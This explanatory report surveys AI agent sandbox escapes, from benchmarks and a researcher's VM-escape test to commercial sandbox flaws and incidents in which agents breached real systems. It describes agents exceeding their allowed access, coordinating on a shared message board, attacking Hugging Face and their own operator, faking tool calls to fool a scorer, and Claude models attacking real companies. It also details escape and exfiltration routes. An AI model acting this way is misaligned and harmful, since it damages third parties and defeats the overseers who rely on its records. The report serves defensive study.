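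Weaknesses like those in the easiest tasks occur in practice. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) examines AI agents built for security testing. Two, CAI and PentAGI, give the container access to Docker's control socket, which is the weakness in one of the level 1 tasks. Three others have no sandbox at the operating-system level. These are a few specialized tools, so the findings don't show how common such settings are in mainstream coding agents.

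The benchmark also favored escape because nobody was monitoring the containers, so the agents did not need to avoid detection. Real operators may monitor theirs. Cloudflare's monitoring software, for example, detected a test of the Copy Fail attack within minutes. Marchand and colleagues warn against reading their results as the likelihood of a successful attack on a defended production system.

But the agents also ran in simple software without web search, long-term memory or a separate planning component, any of which might have raised their scores. Nobody has measured whether these handicaps outweigh the advantages the test gave them, so the benchmark can't provide even a rough escape rate for real deployments.

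### Testing the sandbox as well as the model

Every SandboxEscapeBench task uses a container with a planted weakness. The benchmark therefore has no control task to test whether a model can escape without a planted weakness. In Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, eight of the 15 challenges ask an agent to escape from a container. Seven of these containers have a planted misconfiguration, and the eighth serves as a control, with default settings and no deliberate weakness.

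To pass, an agent had to write a file on the host, which is a stricter requirement than reading one. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all escaped from the same five misconfigured containers and failed on the same two. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to escape from the default container. This is some evidence that default settings can prevent an escape, but it comes from a single model that is now far from the strongest.

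GPT-4o-mini, a small and much older model, did as well as GPT-5, probably because the instructions included hints about techniques and file locations, which removed much of the work of finding the weakness. Inspect Evals offers a harder version without hints but has published no results for it.

One of the shared failures was probably due to the test itself. The agents had to build code and load it into the kernel, but the container lacked the files needed to build it. In SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 succeeded in every run of a similar task.

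The other seven challenges cover ways to do harm without breaking the container. In three of them the agent has to send a secret past network restrictions, and in four it has to find planted credentials. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all but one of these, and that one depended on a simulated cloud metadata service that was missing from the setup. In the network challenges, the scoring program looks for the secret in the agent's output, so an agent could apparently pass by printing the secret without sending it anywhere.

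Operators can also run SandboxBench on their own containers. If the agent fails, however, they can't tell whether the sandbox blocked the attack or the agent simply wasn't good enough. Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025), in *SandboxEval*, avoided this ambiguity by leaving the model out. They wrote 51 small test programs, each of which attempts one specific action that a sandbox might need to prevent:

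- 19 collect information about the system and its files.
- 17 explore or change files and their permissions.
- 8 try to contact the outside world.
- 7 attempt dangerous operations, such as filling the disk or gaining root access.

Rabin and colleagues ran the tests on Dyff, an open-source framework for assessing AI models. The results largely confirmed that Dyff restricted untrusted code as intended. They also showed that code in the container could read environment variables, which are settings passed to a program and sometimes include passwords. This finding led to a review of the orchestrator's configuration. Some failed tests are harmless, since a program may have a good reason to know the time zone, for example.

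Fixed tests are easy to repeat after every change to a sandbox, and their results don't depend on which model is available. But a fixed program can't look for an unexpected route or combine several small permissions as an agent can. A sandbox could do well on all 51 tests and still run a kernel with a known flaw. An operator would benefit from running fixed tests routinely and occasionally having a strong agent attack the sandbox.

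Rashidi describes ShellSieve, which used a language model to search for gaps in lists of forbidden commands that people had actually written. ShellSieve collected 1,709 lists from the code-sharing site GitHub, had the model propose ways around them, and ran the proposals in a sandbox to see whether they worked. Depending on the kind of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists had gaps. These lists restrict what an agent may type and are a much weaker barrier than a container, so the figures don't show how often a model could escape a container.

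There is also little evidence on whether isolation protects better than fine-grained permissions, which limit what an agent may do action by action. Rashidi found that researchers test both against attackers but almost never compare them on a shared benchmark. Operators therefore have few published figures to help them decide which to strengthen first.

### Agents that nobody asked to escape

SandboxEscapeBench assigned escape as the goal, so its results don't show how often an agent would try to escape during ordinary work. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tests this on Anthropic's own models. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside the sandbox that would help it finish. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes 26 flawed sandboxes, including Docker containers,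 gVisor and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress urgency or ask the model to search for something, but they never ask or authorize it to leave the sandbox.

Recent Claude models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of cases. The researchers separately counted how often a model went on to use what it found there without reasonable grounds to think this was allowed. The rate was 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, but only 0.6% to 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Anthropic is not certain why newer models do better but thinks training on respecting boundaries may have helped.

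Models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report missing permissions. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less. The researchers then added Claude Code's auto mode, which checks actions before they run, and a tool for reporting sandbox flaws. With all three measures, unauthorized use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

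These measures are likely to work best on an agent whose only goal is to finish its task. A hijacked agent may follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's, and a malicious one may ignore the operator's instructions to pursue its own goals. Anthropic also cautions that the scenarios are deliberately tempting, so the rates are not probabilities for normal use. It adds that the measures don't replace repairing the sandbox and configuring it correctly. Still, the results are direct evidence that an agent pursuing its task may leave its sandbox even without an attacker or a hostile goal.

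### Advice to operators

Marchand and colleagues advise agent developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default and to test their own configurations with the benchmark. Configuring containers carefully would remove the weaknesses in the easiest tasks, and installing patches promptly would remove the known kernel and runtime flaws.

They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which warns that the separation between ordinary containers sharing a kernel is generally not a strong enough security boundary by itself. The NCSC recommends at least a hypervisor, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove unnecessary network access and other privileges. MITRE also considers containers generally weaker than virtual machines, because an operating-system kernel typically has a larger attack surface than a hypervisor. Even the NCSC's minimum may not hold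 against the strongest agents, since one escaped from a virtual machine in Dinaburg's test (*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, 2026).

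## Researchers' tests of virtual machines and commercial agent sandboxes

SandboxEscapeBench runs its containers inside virtual machines because its designers expected that models would not escape the virtual machines. In August 2026, Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape the kind of virtual machine that Dinaburg normally used as a sandbox. Dinaburg had early access to the model.

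### Three rounds against an ordinary virtual machine

The virtual machine ran on Dinaburg's Linux development computer and used KVM and QEMU. KVM is the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines using the processor's virtualization features. QEMU is the virtual machine monitor, which simulates the virtual machine's devices. The agent could log in to the virtual machine and do anything there. Its goal was to break out and read a particular file. It worked for hours with little guidance, and Dinaburg's main job was to restart the computer when the agent froze it.

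After each round, Dinaburg updated some of the software and let the agent try again.

| Round | Updated beforehand | Components with flaws | State of the repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | KVM | Public for weeks, but not installed on this computer |
| 2 | The kernel, to the latest version for Debian 12 | libslirp, a networking library | Missing from Debian 12's copy of the library |
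| 3 | QEMU and libslirp, rebuilt from the latest source | QEMU, KVM and libslirp | None for three zero-days; one KVM repair had not reached Debian's kernel |

The KVM flaw in round 1 is CVE-2026-53359, also called Januscape. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359*, a guest can cause a mismatch in KVM's records of the guest's memory, which leads the host to use memory it has already released. Underhill (2026), in *Januscape Linux VM Escape Flaw Affects Intel and AMD Systems*, reports that the flaw existed for about 16 years before developers fixed it in June 2026. It became public on July 6. Five days later, Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, still listed the fix as pending for all seven affected releases of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. The attack works only if the host allows nested virtualization, running virtual machines inside a virtual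 machine. Operators who didn't need that feature could protect themselves by turning it off.

Public demonstration code for Januscape only crashed the host. The agent wrote and tried its own attack within about an hour, but this froze the host too. Dinaburg counts the attempt as an escape, believing the agent would have succeeded after more revision. A strict count would be two escapes and one crash.

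In round 2, the agent attacked libslirp, which connects a guest to the network. Dinaburg had not known what libslirp was, let alone that Debian 12, a deliberately slow-changing version of Linux, supplied an outdated copy. An operator can't keep a sandbox up to date without knowing which libraries it contains. The agent combined a catalogued flaw, CVE-2026-9539, with a bug that the library's developers had fixed without requesting a CVE number. A scanner that looks only for known CVEs would have missed the second bug.

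For round 3, Dinaburg also removed the QEMU features that the virtual machine didn't need. The agent worked for roughly 12 hours and escaped by chaining four flaws: one in QEMU, two in KVM and one in libslirp. Developers had already fixed one of the KVM flaws in the main version of Linux, but nobody had recognized it as a security problem, so Debian's kernel lacked the fix. Dinaburg had not rebuilt the kernel, so even this round did not test fully current software. A newer kernel would have broken this chain, although the agent might have found another way to complete it.

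The agent also found four flaws that it did not use in the final attack. AppArmor blocked one route, through the host's printing service, by denying access to sensitive files. The agent could not use a flaw in QEMU's simulated display because Dinaburg ran the virtual machine without a display. Restricting host services and removing unneeded devices therefore closed some routes, even to an agent that could find zero-days.

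### How far the result applies

Dinaburg tested one model on one computer, which is enough to show that such an escape is possible but not to estimate how often an agent would succeed. The post doesn't give the cost of the test, so readers can't tell how many attackers could afford to repeat it.

The agent also had an advantage that a confined agent would lack. Dinaburg started it on the host, outside the virtual machine, because failed attacks were likely to crash the virtual machine. From there, it could presumably look up the exact versions of the kernel and libraries it was attacking. An agent inside the virtual machine would have to work out or guess much of this information, and a wrong guess could crash the host. Dinaburg acknowledged that starting the agent on the host could let it cheat, but reasoned that a person could check the final attack for this.

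Dinaburg also restarted the computer after each crash and let the agent continue, which a commercial operator probably would not do. The agent could download source code and research papers, which a stricter network filter would have prevented.

Dinaburg had switched off Linux's protections against processor flaws. The agent discovered this and tried to read the host's memory through such a flaw, but the method was too unreliable, so this setting probably did not decide the outcome. The other advantages may have made the agent much faster, but the flaws in QEMU, KVM and libslirp would also exist on other computers with the same software.

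### Whether developers can fix all the flaws

Dinaburg concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much software to contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quotes this conclusion and states that such containment "won't work".

Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, objected that this makes the problem sound permanent. One argued that a model can exploit only flaws that exist, so if AI companies and virtualization developers used the same models to find and fix those flaws, "eventually it will run out of things to exploit". Another rejected the comparison with weapons and armor, because a stronger weapon can defeat any given armor but greater skill doesn't help against a program with no exploitable flaws.

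Other commenters doubted that developers would get that far with QEMU, which has a huge number of features written in languages prone to memory errors. Companies that use AI to write code faster may also add bugs faster. One commenter expected attackers to have a stronger financial incentive than defenders to pay for the search for bugs.

QEMU's security depends largely on which parts of it an operator uses. One commenter distinguished a secure subset of QEMU from its many other features. The commenter said that libslirp is outside this subset and that operators should replace it with a newer tool, and that the worst flaws in Dinaburg's test were in KVM. According to a comment on Schneier's blog, the QEMU maintainer Paolo Bonzini said that the faulty QEMU feature in the final chain was needed only for Windows XP and 2003 and should be retired. Dinaburg also recommends limiting the features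 available to the agent.

The argument that flaws are finite is sound for a program that stays the same, but Linux and QEMU keep changing, and repairs take time to reach users. In the first two rounds, the agent used only flaws that developers had already fixed, so faster updates would have protected Dinaburg's computer, while finding more bugs would not. Only the final round required new discoveries. A sustained fall in reports of KVM flaws, despite continued searching by strong models, would be good evidence that developers are catching up. One Hacker News commenter thought that the first wave of AI-assisted reports had slowed for KVM on common PC processors, but gave no figures.

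### A smaller monitor that still depends on KVM

Dinaburg also ran the agent against Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine monitor. The agent froze the computer by exploiting kernel flaws that developers had already fixed in the main version of Linux, but it did not escape. Dinaburg calls Firecracker a substantially harder target, but thinks the agent might have succeeded with more time. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single attempt of unstated length.

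Vercel, a cloud company, uses Firecracker for Vercel Sandbox, a service that runs untrusted code, including code from AI agents. Vercel (2026) assumes that this code is hostile and has full control of the guest's kernel. The company's chief technology officer used an openly available model with no safeguards to attack the service. The model did not escape, but it mapped the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas, and wrote a program to search for bugs automatically. Vercel then offered outside researchers up to $50,000 for each reported flaw, and up to $1 million in total, from August 18 to September 1, 2026.

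Vercel's sandbox bounty program uncovered a KVM zero-day, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). The researcher, Paulos Yibelo, described it as a full escape from a guest to root on the host, and Vercel's chief executive confirmed the zero-day on October 3. Firecracker relies on KVM to run its guests, so replacing QEMU with Firecracker removes a lot of device code but not KVM. As of October 5, Vercel had not published a CVE number, the affected kernel versions or the conditions for the attack, so it was unclear how many other services had the same weakness.

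### Programs that trust the agent's files

On a developer's own computer, a coding agent usually works in a project folder that other programs also use. Code editors, for example, read settings from the folder and run tools they find there. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports Pillar Security's tests of this arrangement in four products: the code editor Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most of the seven findings, the agent wrote only to files it was allowed to change. A program outside the sandbox then ran those files or followed instructions in them.

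One attack used Cursor's Python extension. When the extension opens a project, it finds the program that runs the project's Python code and starts that program to learn its version and other details. The agent could alter the program, which the extension would then start outside the sandbox with the user's permissions. The extension acted as a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's account.

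| Product | Where the boundary failed | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could reach Docker's control socket | Fixed |
| Cursor | The Python extension ran a program that the agent had altered | Fixed |
| Cursor | The Git extension followed settings stored where the sandbox did not protect them | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The editor ran commands from a settings file in the project | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
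| Codex | The rules for safe commands checked a Git command's name but not its options | Fixed in version 0.95.0; OpenAI paid a bounty |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task that the agent had written | Google lowered its severity |
| Antigravity | The sandbox's rules allowed anything that they did not expressly forbid | Google lowered its severity |

The Codex rules for safe commands and Antigravity's list of forbidden actions were both faulty controls on the agent, so they don't fit the description in The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, which reports that the researchers never touched the sandboxes themselves. Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, considers a sandbox profile that allows everything by default closer to a suggestion than a restriction. Its developers have to anticipate every dangerous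 feature of the operating system, and ShellSieve's results for lists of forbidden commands suggest that people rarely do.

Google lowered the severity because the attacks are difficult to carry out. A user must first trust a project that contains hidden instructions for the agent, or be deceived in some other way. This is an obstacle for attackers, but probably a modest one, because developers often open projects written by strangers. An agent trying to complete a task might also change such files without any attacker being involved. Anthropic has observed that more capable models are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

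Pillar has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software that monitors these handoffs between agents and other programs, but the vendors' repairs are good evidence that most of the flaws were real. The series shows that an agent could exploit such flaws but doesn't measure how often that would happen.

Cohen and colleagues recommend that sandboxes forbid everything by default and apply the agent's restrictions to the helper programs that act on its files. They also recommend requiring a person's approval before an agent changes a file that triggers automatic actions. Some projects would need such approvals often, because editing build and test settings is part of ordinary programming. Vendors, however, have been moving toward fewer approvals.

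### A virtual machine that contains the host's files

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could run in a virtual machine on the user's computer. On a Mac, the virtual machine had write access to the host's filesystem, but only the virtual machine's root user was supposed to be able to use it. Researchers at Accomplish AI announced on July 23, 2026, that an agent could get around this restriction. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the agent became root by exploiting CVE-2026-46331, a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel. It could then read and change files throughout the Mac, including login keys and cloud credentials, although the user had shared only one folder.

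Once the researchers controlled the guest, they could reach the host without breaking the hypervisor, because the developers had connected the two filesystems and relied on the guest's kernel to guard the connection. If the developers had shared only the chosen folder with the virtual machine, it would have contained this attack.

Accomplish AI estimated that the problem exposed about 500,000 Mac users. Anthropic classed the report as informative and did not issue a direct fix. The next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, which protected users who kept that setting. Users who ran it locally remained exposed unless they tightened the settings.

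Docker made related mistakes in Docker Sandboxes, its product for isolating coding agents. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists two severe flaws from September 2026 in the features that share files and local communication channels with the guest. In CVE-2026-79994, the host checked a channel's path and then looked it up again before connecting, an error that Fan and colleagues found repeatedly in container software. Replacing a container with a virtual machine doesn't remove this error if privileged host programs still handle paths that the guest controls.

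### Approved destinations

An agent can leak data without touching the host's files if its network filter leaves a route open. Vercel warns in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that one such route is enough for untrusted code, which may not need to break out of its virtual machine. Vercel therefore runs its filter on the host, where code in the sandbox can't change it.

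In October 2026, the security startup AIR reported a way around Vercel's filter. Smalley (2026) explains in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that code in the sandbox could send a specially made digital certificate to an approved server. When that server processed the certificate, it contacted a server the attacker controlled and passed on the secret data. The filter worked as the operator intended, since the sandbox itself had connected only to a permitted destination.

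AIR's co-founder called the leak very hard to patch and said Vercel needed time because it was not yet clear how to fix it. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the method in an attack, but could not rule it out. The flaw lets an agent send information out, which is serious if the sandbox holds passwords or source code, but it doesn't give the agent control of Vercel's servers.

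According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), Docker Sandboxes restricted web traffic to permitted domains but did not apply this restriction to the lookups that translate domain names into addresses. A program could look up any name, so it could send out data hidden in the names. Hijacked agents had earlier used essentially the same route through Claude Code's ping command.

A later flaw in the same product affected the proxy that adds secret keys to an agent's requests. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that Docker recorded the permitted destinations when a developer first approved a third-party add-on, but did not check them again on later runs. If the add-on's author released a malicious update with a different destination, Docker would send the key there without asking the developer. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI,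 Anthropic and GitHub, and the security logs did not record that Docker had added a key. Docker fixed the flaw on November 30, 2026.

The theft would work even though the key never entered the sandbox, because the proxy itself would send it to the wrong place.

### Which failures vendors agree to fix

Vendors and researchers sometimes disagree about whether a failure is a vulnerability. On July 1, 2026, the security company Armadin described an attack on the Windows version of Claude Cowork. A program on the host relayed commands to Cowork's virtual machine and accepted them only from software signed by Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) explains that Armadin loaded its own code into a signed Anthropic program and sent commands from there. The relay did not check two of the settings in these commands, so Armadin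 could become root in the virtual machine and switch off its network filter.

Anthropic had replied in March, four days after receiving the report, that this did not qualify as a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. That is a reasonable objection to calling it an agent escape, since the attack goes from the host into the virtual machine and an agent confined inside could not have started it. The objection doesn't apply to Accomplish AI's finding, in which the agent started inside the virtual machine and reached the host.

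Vercel treats the virtual machine as its security boundary and the container inside it as a convenience for developers, so its bounty program excluded container escapes that reached only the guest operating system. Customers who put two agents in separate containers within one Vercel sandbox would be relying on a barrier that the company does not promise to defend.

QEMU treats a bug as a vulnerability only if it breaks guest isolation in certain supported configurations, and even its developers were not entirely sure which configurations those were. In a May 2026 exchange in The Mail Archive (2026), one developer believed that only KVM and Xen, two of the hypervisors that QEMU can work with, were expected to be secure. Another replied that the project's documentation included all the virtualization options. An operator could easily choose a configuration whose bugs the developers regard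 as ordinary faults. Repairs for such bugs may come without a CVE number, as did the libslirp repair missing from Dinaburg's computer.

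## Incidents in which agents left their test environments

Dinaburg told an agent to break out, and the Siren researchers put something useful outside the sandbox. Agents have also left test environments when nobody had planned for it, and in several cases they broke into real organizations' systems. Most of these incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent attacks a practice target to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag.

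OpenAI's *o1 system card*, from September 2024, describes an early and harmless example. A version of o1-preview without its final safety training was supposed to attack a program in another container and retrieve a flag, but a bug had kept that container from starting. While looking for the container, the model found that it could reach Docker's control interface on the virtual machine hosting the exercise, because of a misconfiguration. It used the interface to start a new copy of the broken container that printed the flag. OpenAI considered this ordinary troubleshooting, though it noted that the model had gathered more access once its original goal proved impossible. The company did not rely on the container or the virtual machine for security, so the agent reached nothing of value.

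### The package service that every agent shared

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI trained and tested agents in a research environment that gave each run its own container. Many of these containers had no direct internet connection. They installed packages from Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI hosted as an internal mirror. Some could also use WebCache, a service that fetched web pages under central controls. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many runs used the same Artifactory credential by design. Artifactory also doesn't keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could see what agents in other containers had fetched.

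On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It tried to make Artifactory, the package server, fetch them. This failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database and left a note on Artifactory asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and began to reply. They were using the server as a message board through the access OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw.

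On May 26, agents got Artifactory to request outside pages for them, the same kind of attack that had worked on Capital One's server. Around the same time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The leak may also have affected what later models learned. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on June 11 OpenAI began training a highly persistent research model, which had access to Artifactory and to the messages that earlier agents had left. This model later did most of the hacking. In one of the training runs that contributed to it, OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on and had sometimes been rewarded for it.

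### A benchmark with impossible tasks

The tests that led to the break-in used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. Each task describes a known flaw and asks the agent to turn it into a working attack. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) reports that academic researchers published the benchmark in May 2026, when the best model solved 157 tasks. OpenAI ran the benchmark without the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

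ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks have no solution, because the flaw doesn't allow the required attack. But OpenAI found only 198 tasks (22%) that none of the models it tested had ever answered correctly. If both figures are right, agents sometimes obtained the flag in a way the designers did not intend.

The impossible tasks mattered because agents that could not complete them honestly kept looking for other ways to succeed. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation of the incident.

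### Two alerts that did not end it

On June 26, agents exploited a zero-day vulnerability in an old part of Artifactory's login system to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. They created their own accounts and installed plugins that ran commands on the server.

The next day, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a systematic search for open network services. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognized that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. Responders expect port sweeps during a hacking test, so an alert that would have seemed serious elsewhere may have looked routine.

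The agents' traffic then overloaded Artifactory, which stopped working late on July 4. An alert on July 5 led responders to the unauthorized administrator account and the plugins. This time they took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. OpenAI also stopped giving new workloads the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests that agents could send. It reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed the cybersecurity tests on July 7.

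These repairs dealt with the attack that responders had found, but agents could still reach a new Artifactory server with internet access. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood why the message board mattered, and the new tests still contained impossible tasks. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the server came online, an agent used it to reach an outside website.

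### From the rebuilt server to Hugging Face

Agents also set up a new message board, this time by writing messages in folder names. The following table shows the main route from there to Hugging Face's production systems and the earlier failures that led to it.

| Date in 2026 | Layer | Control that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 12 onward | Package service | Separation between runs, because many agents used one server and one credential |
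| May 26 | Package service | The block on internet access, because the server made outside requests for agents |
| June 26 | Package service's login system | The limit on administrator rights, through a zero-day |
| July 8 and 9 | Rebuilt package service | The new request restrictions, through another previously unknown flaw |
| July 9 | Container | The boundary between the container and its parent virtual machine |
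| July 10 | Hugging Face user accounts | Secrecy of login credentials, because 14 of them were in a public dataset |
| July 11 | Hugging Face's dataset servers | Safe handling of files that users upload |
| July 11 and 12 | Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters | Separation between ordinary workloads and cluster administration |
| July 12 and 13 | Hugging Face's private network | Network restrictions on its source code, because agents had stolen a key to the network |

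On July 9, an agent obtained root access on the virtual machine that hosted its container. OpenAI does not say how. A second agent did the same later that night and tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through Artifactory.

The network controls therefore kept working after an agent broke out of its container, but the agent got around them through Artifactory. Other agents had reached the internet through Artifactory the day before, so the container escape was probably unnecessary. OpenAI's account does not describe any agent breaking through the hypervisor to the physical machine.

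Once online, agents looked for material about their tests on Hugging Face. On July 11, they uploaded a dataset that made one of the company's servers expose its settings, including production credentials. Later that day, they were running commands on one of the company's servers. In under 13 hours, they expanded their access from one server to host-level and administrator access across several clusters. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

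Narrow permissions limited some of the damage. One agent took temporary credentials from a compromised server's metadata service, which let it read information about that server but not the cluster's secrets. Another agent, starting from the same kind of compromised server, could get much further because it found a service-account token with broader access, which led to a credential for the tool that managed Hugging Face's clusters.

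### How 1,200 agents worked together

OpenAI invited staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 95% of the agents used the research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

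Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board. But of 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task but reasoned that it would help the group.

Cooperation helped the agents find out more. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, such as taking down their own practice target to see what would replace it. A lone agent would have little reason to try this, because it could not use the result. The agents could also use each other's discoveries. The agent that found the 14 Hugging Face credentials posted them on the board, where agents in other tests could pick them up. An estimate of escape risk that treats each run as an independent attempt would not account for these effects.

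Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags for their tasks without solving them. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their generated flags and passed.

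The same belief led agents to tamper with their records. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples they found were small tests, and the agents meant to deceive the scorer, not people. But to fake the calls, agents had to break out of the container and replace part of the software that carried out their commands. An operator who stores the only record of an agent's actions where the agent might reach it could therefore lose the evidence of an escape.

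### The events of July 19

OpenAI treats the agents' attacks on its own infrastructure separately because those attacks did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. The first began on July 9, when an agent exploited another zero-day to make Artifactory store a container image under a trusted image's name. Any workload that requested the trusted image could then have received the agent's version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

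The most serious events came ten days later. The Linux kernel on a machine that ran Artifactory had not yet been patched for CVE-2026-53362, a recent flaw that was already public. Agents adapted a published attack, escaped from an Artifactory container and became root on the machine.

In a separate test run on the same day, agents based on a different internal model found a signing key and the code to use it, which earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read without logging in. With the key, agents again made themselves administrators. This access extended to OpenAI's cloud Kubernetes service, where they obtained cluster-administrator rights. They also acquired credentials for the company's cloud identity system and its store of secrets. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. They also created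 public entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

| Layer | Control that failed on July 19 |
| --- | --- |
| Kernel | Installation of a repair for a publicly known flaw |
| Package service | Removal of the earlier agents' stolen key, and access limits on the files that contained it |
| Orchestrator | Limits on what a compromised service could do in the cluster |
| Cloud identity | Protection of credentials that opened other cloud systems |

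The monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity requests at 12:03 UTC. Agents gained root access to the machine almost four hours later, at 15:59. An agent solved its assigned challenge in the intended way at 17:34, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

The alert eventually led responders to discover the attack on Hugging Face. On July 20, a week after the attack ended, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while investigating the same attack, which it had made public on July 16.

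### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the research container service and at first denied all outgoing traffic. It also required every workload in that service to run in a microVM, a virtual machine with very few simulated devices. For high-risk code, the new design has two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster. Other controls are meant to stop a compromised workload or service from changing its own network limits.

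Removing Artifactory probably matters most, because agents used it to communicate, to reach the internet and to attack OpenAI's own systems. The second network layer addresses the weakness that appeared on July 9. If the cluster's rules also restrict the supporting services, an agent that takes over a service should not gain a new way out. The microVM requirement addresses the container escape, which mattered less in reaching Hugging Face.

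High-risk workloads may still use another shared service, which provides cached internet content, when a specific task requires it. On May 26, agents used WebCache, the service it replaces, to write to Hugging Face with leaked credentials and to set up a relay for further requests. The replacement will have to be much stricter. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack the new environment regularly, but its report includes no results from such tests.

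OpenAI's automated monitors now examine models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and they page staff at any hour about severe warnings. If the responding teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that a warning is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On June 27, staff had let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI estimates that the new monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

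### Claude and the open internet connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 cybersecurity test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude broke into a real organization's systems. They involved six runs, or about 1 in every 23,500. All three happened in environments from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

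In four of the six runs, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. The model attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognized in all four runs that the system was real, but that did not make it stop.

In an exercise involving a fictional company, documents told the company's employees to install a particular package, so Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package with that name on the public registry PyPI. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude obtained credentials from that system and used them to get further into the security company's infrastructure.

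An internal research model could not reach its practice target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and used well-known methods to break into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

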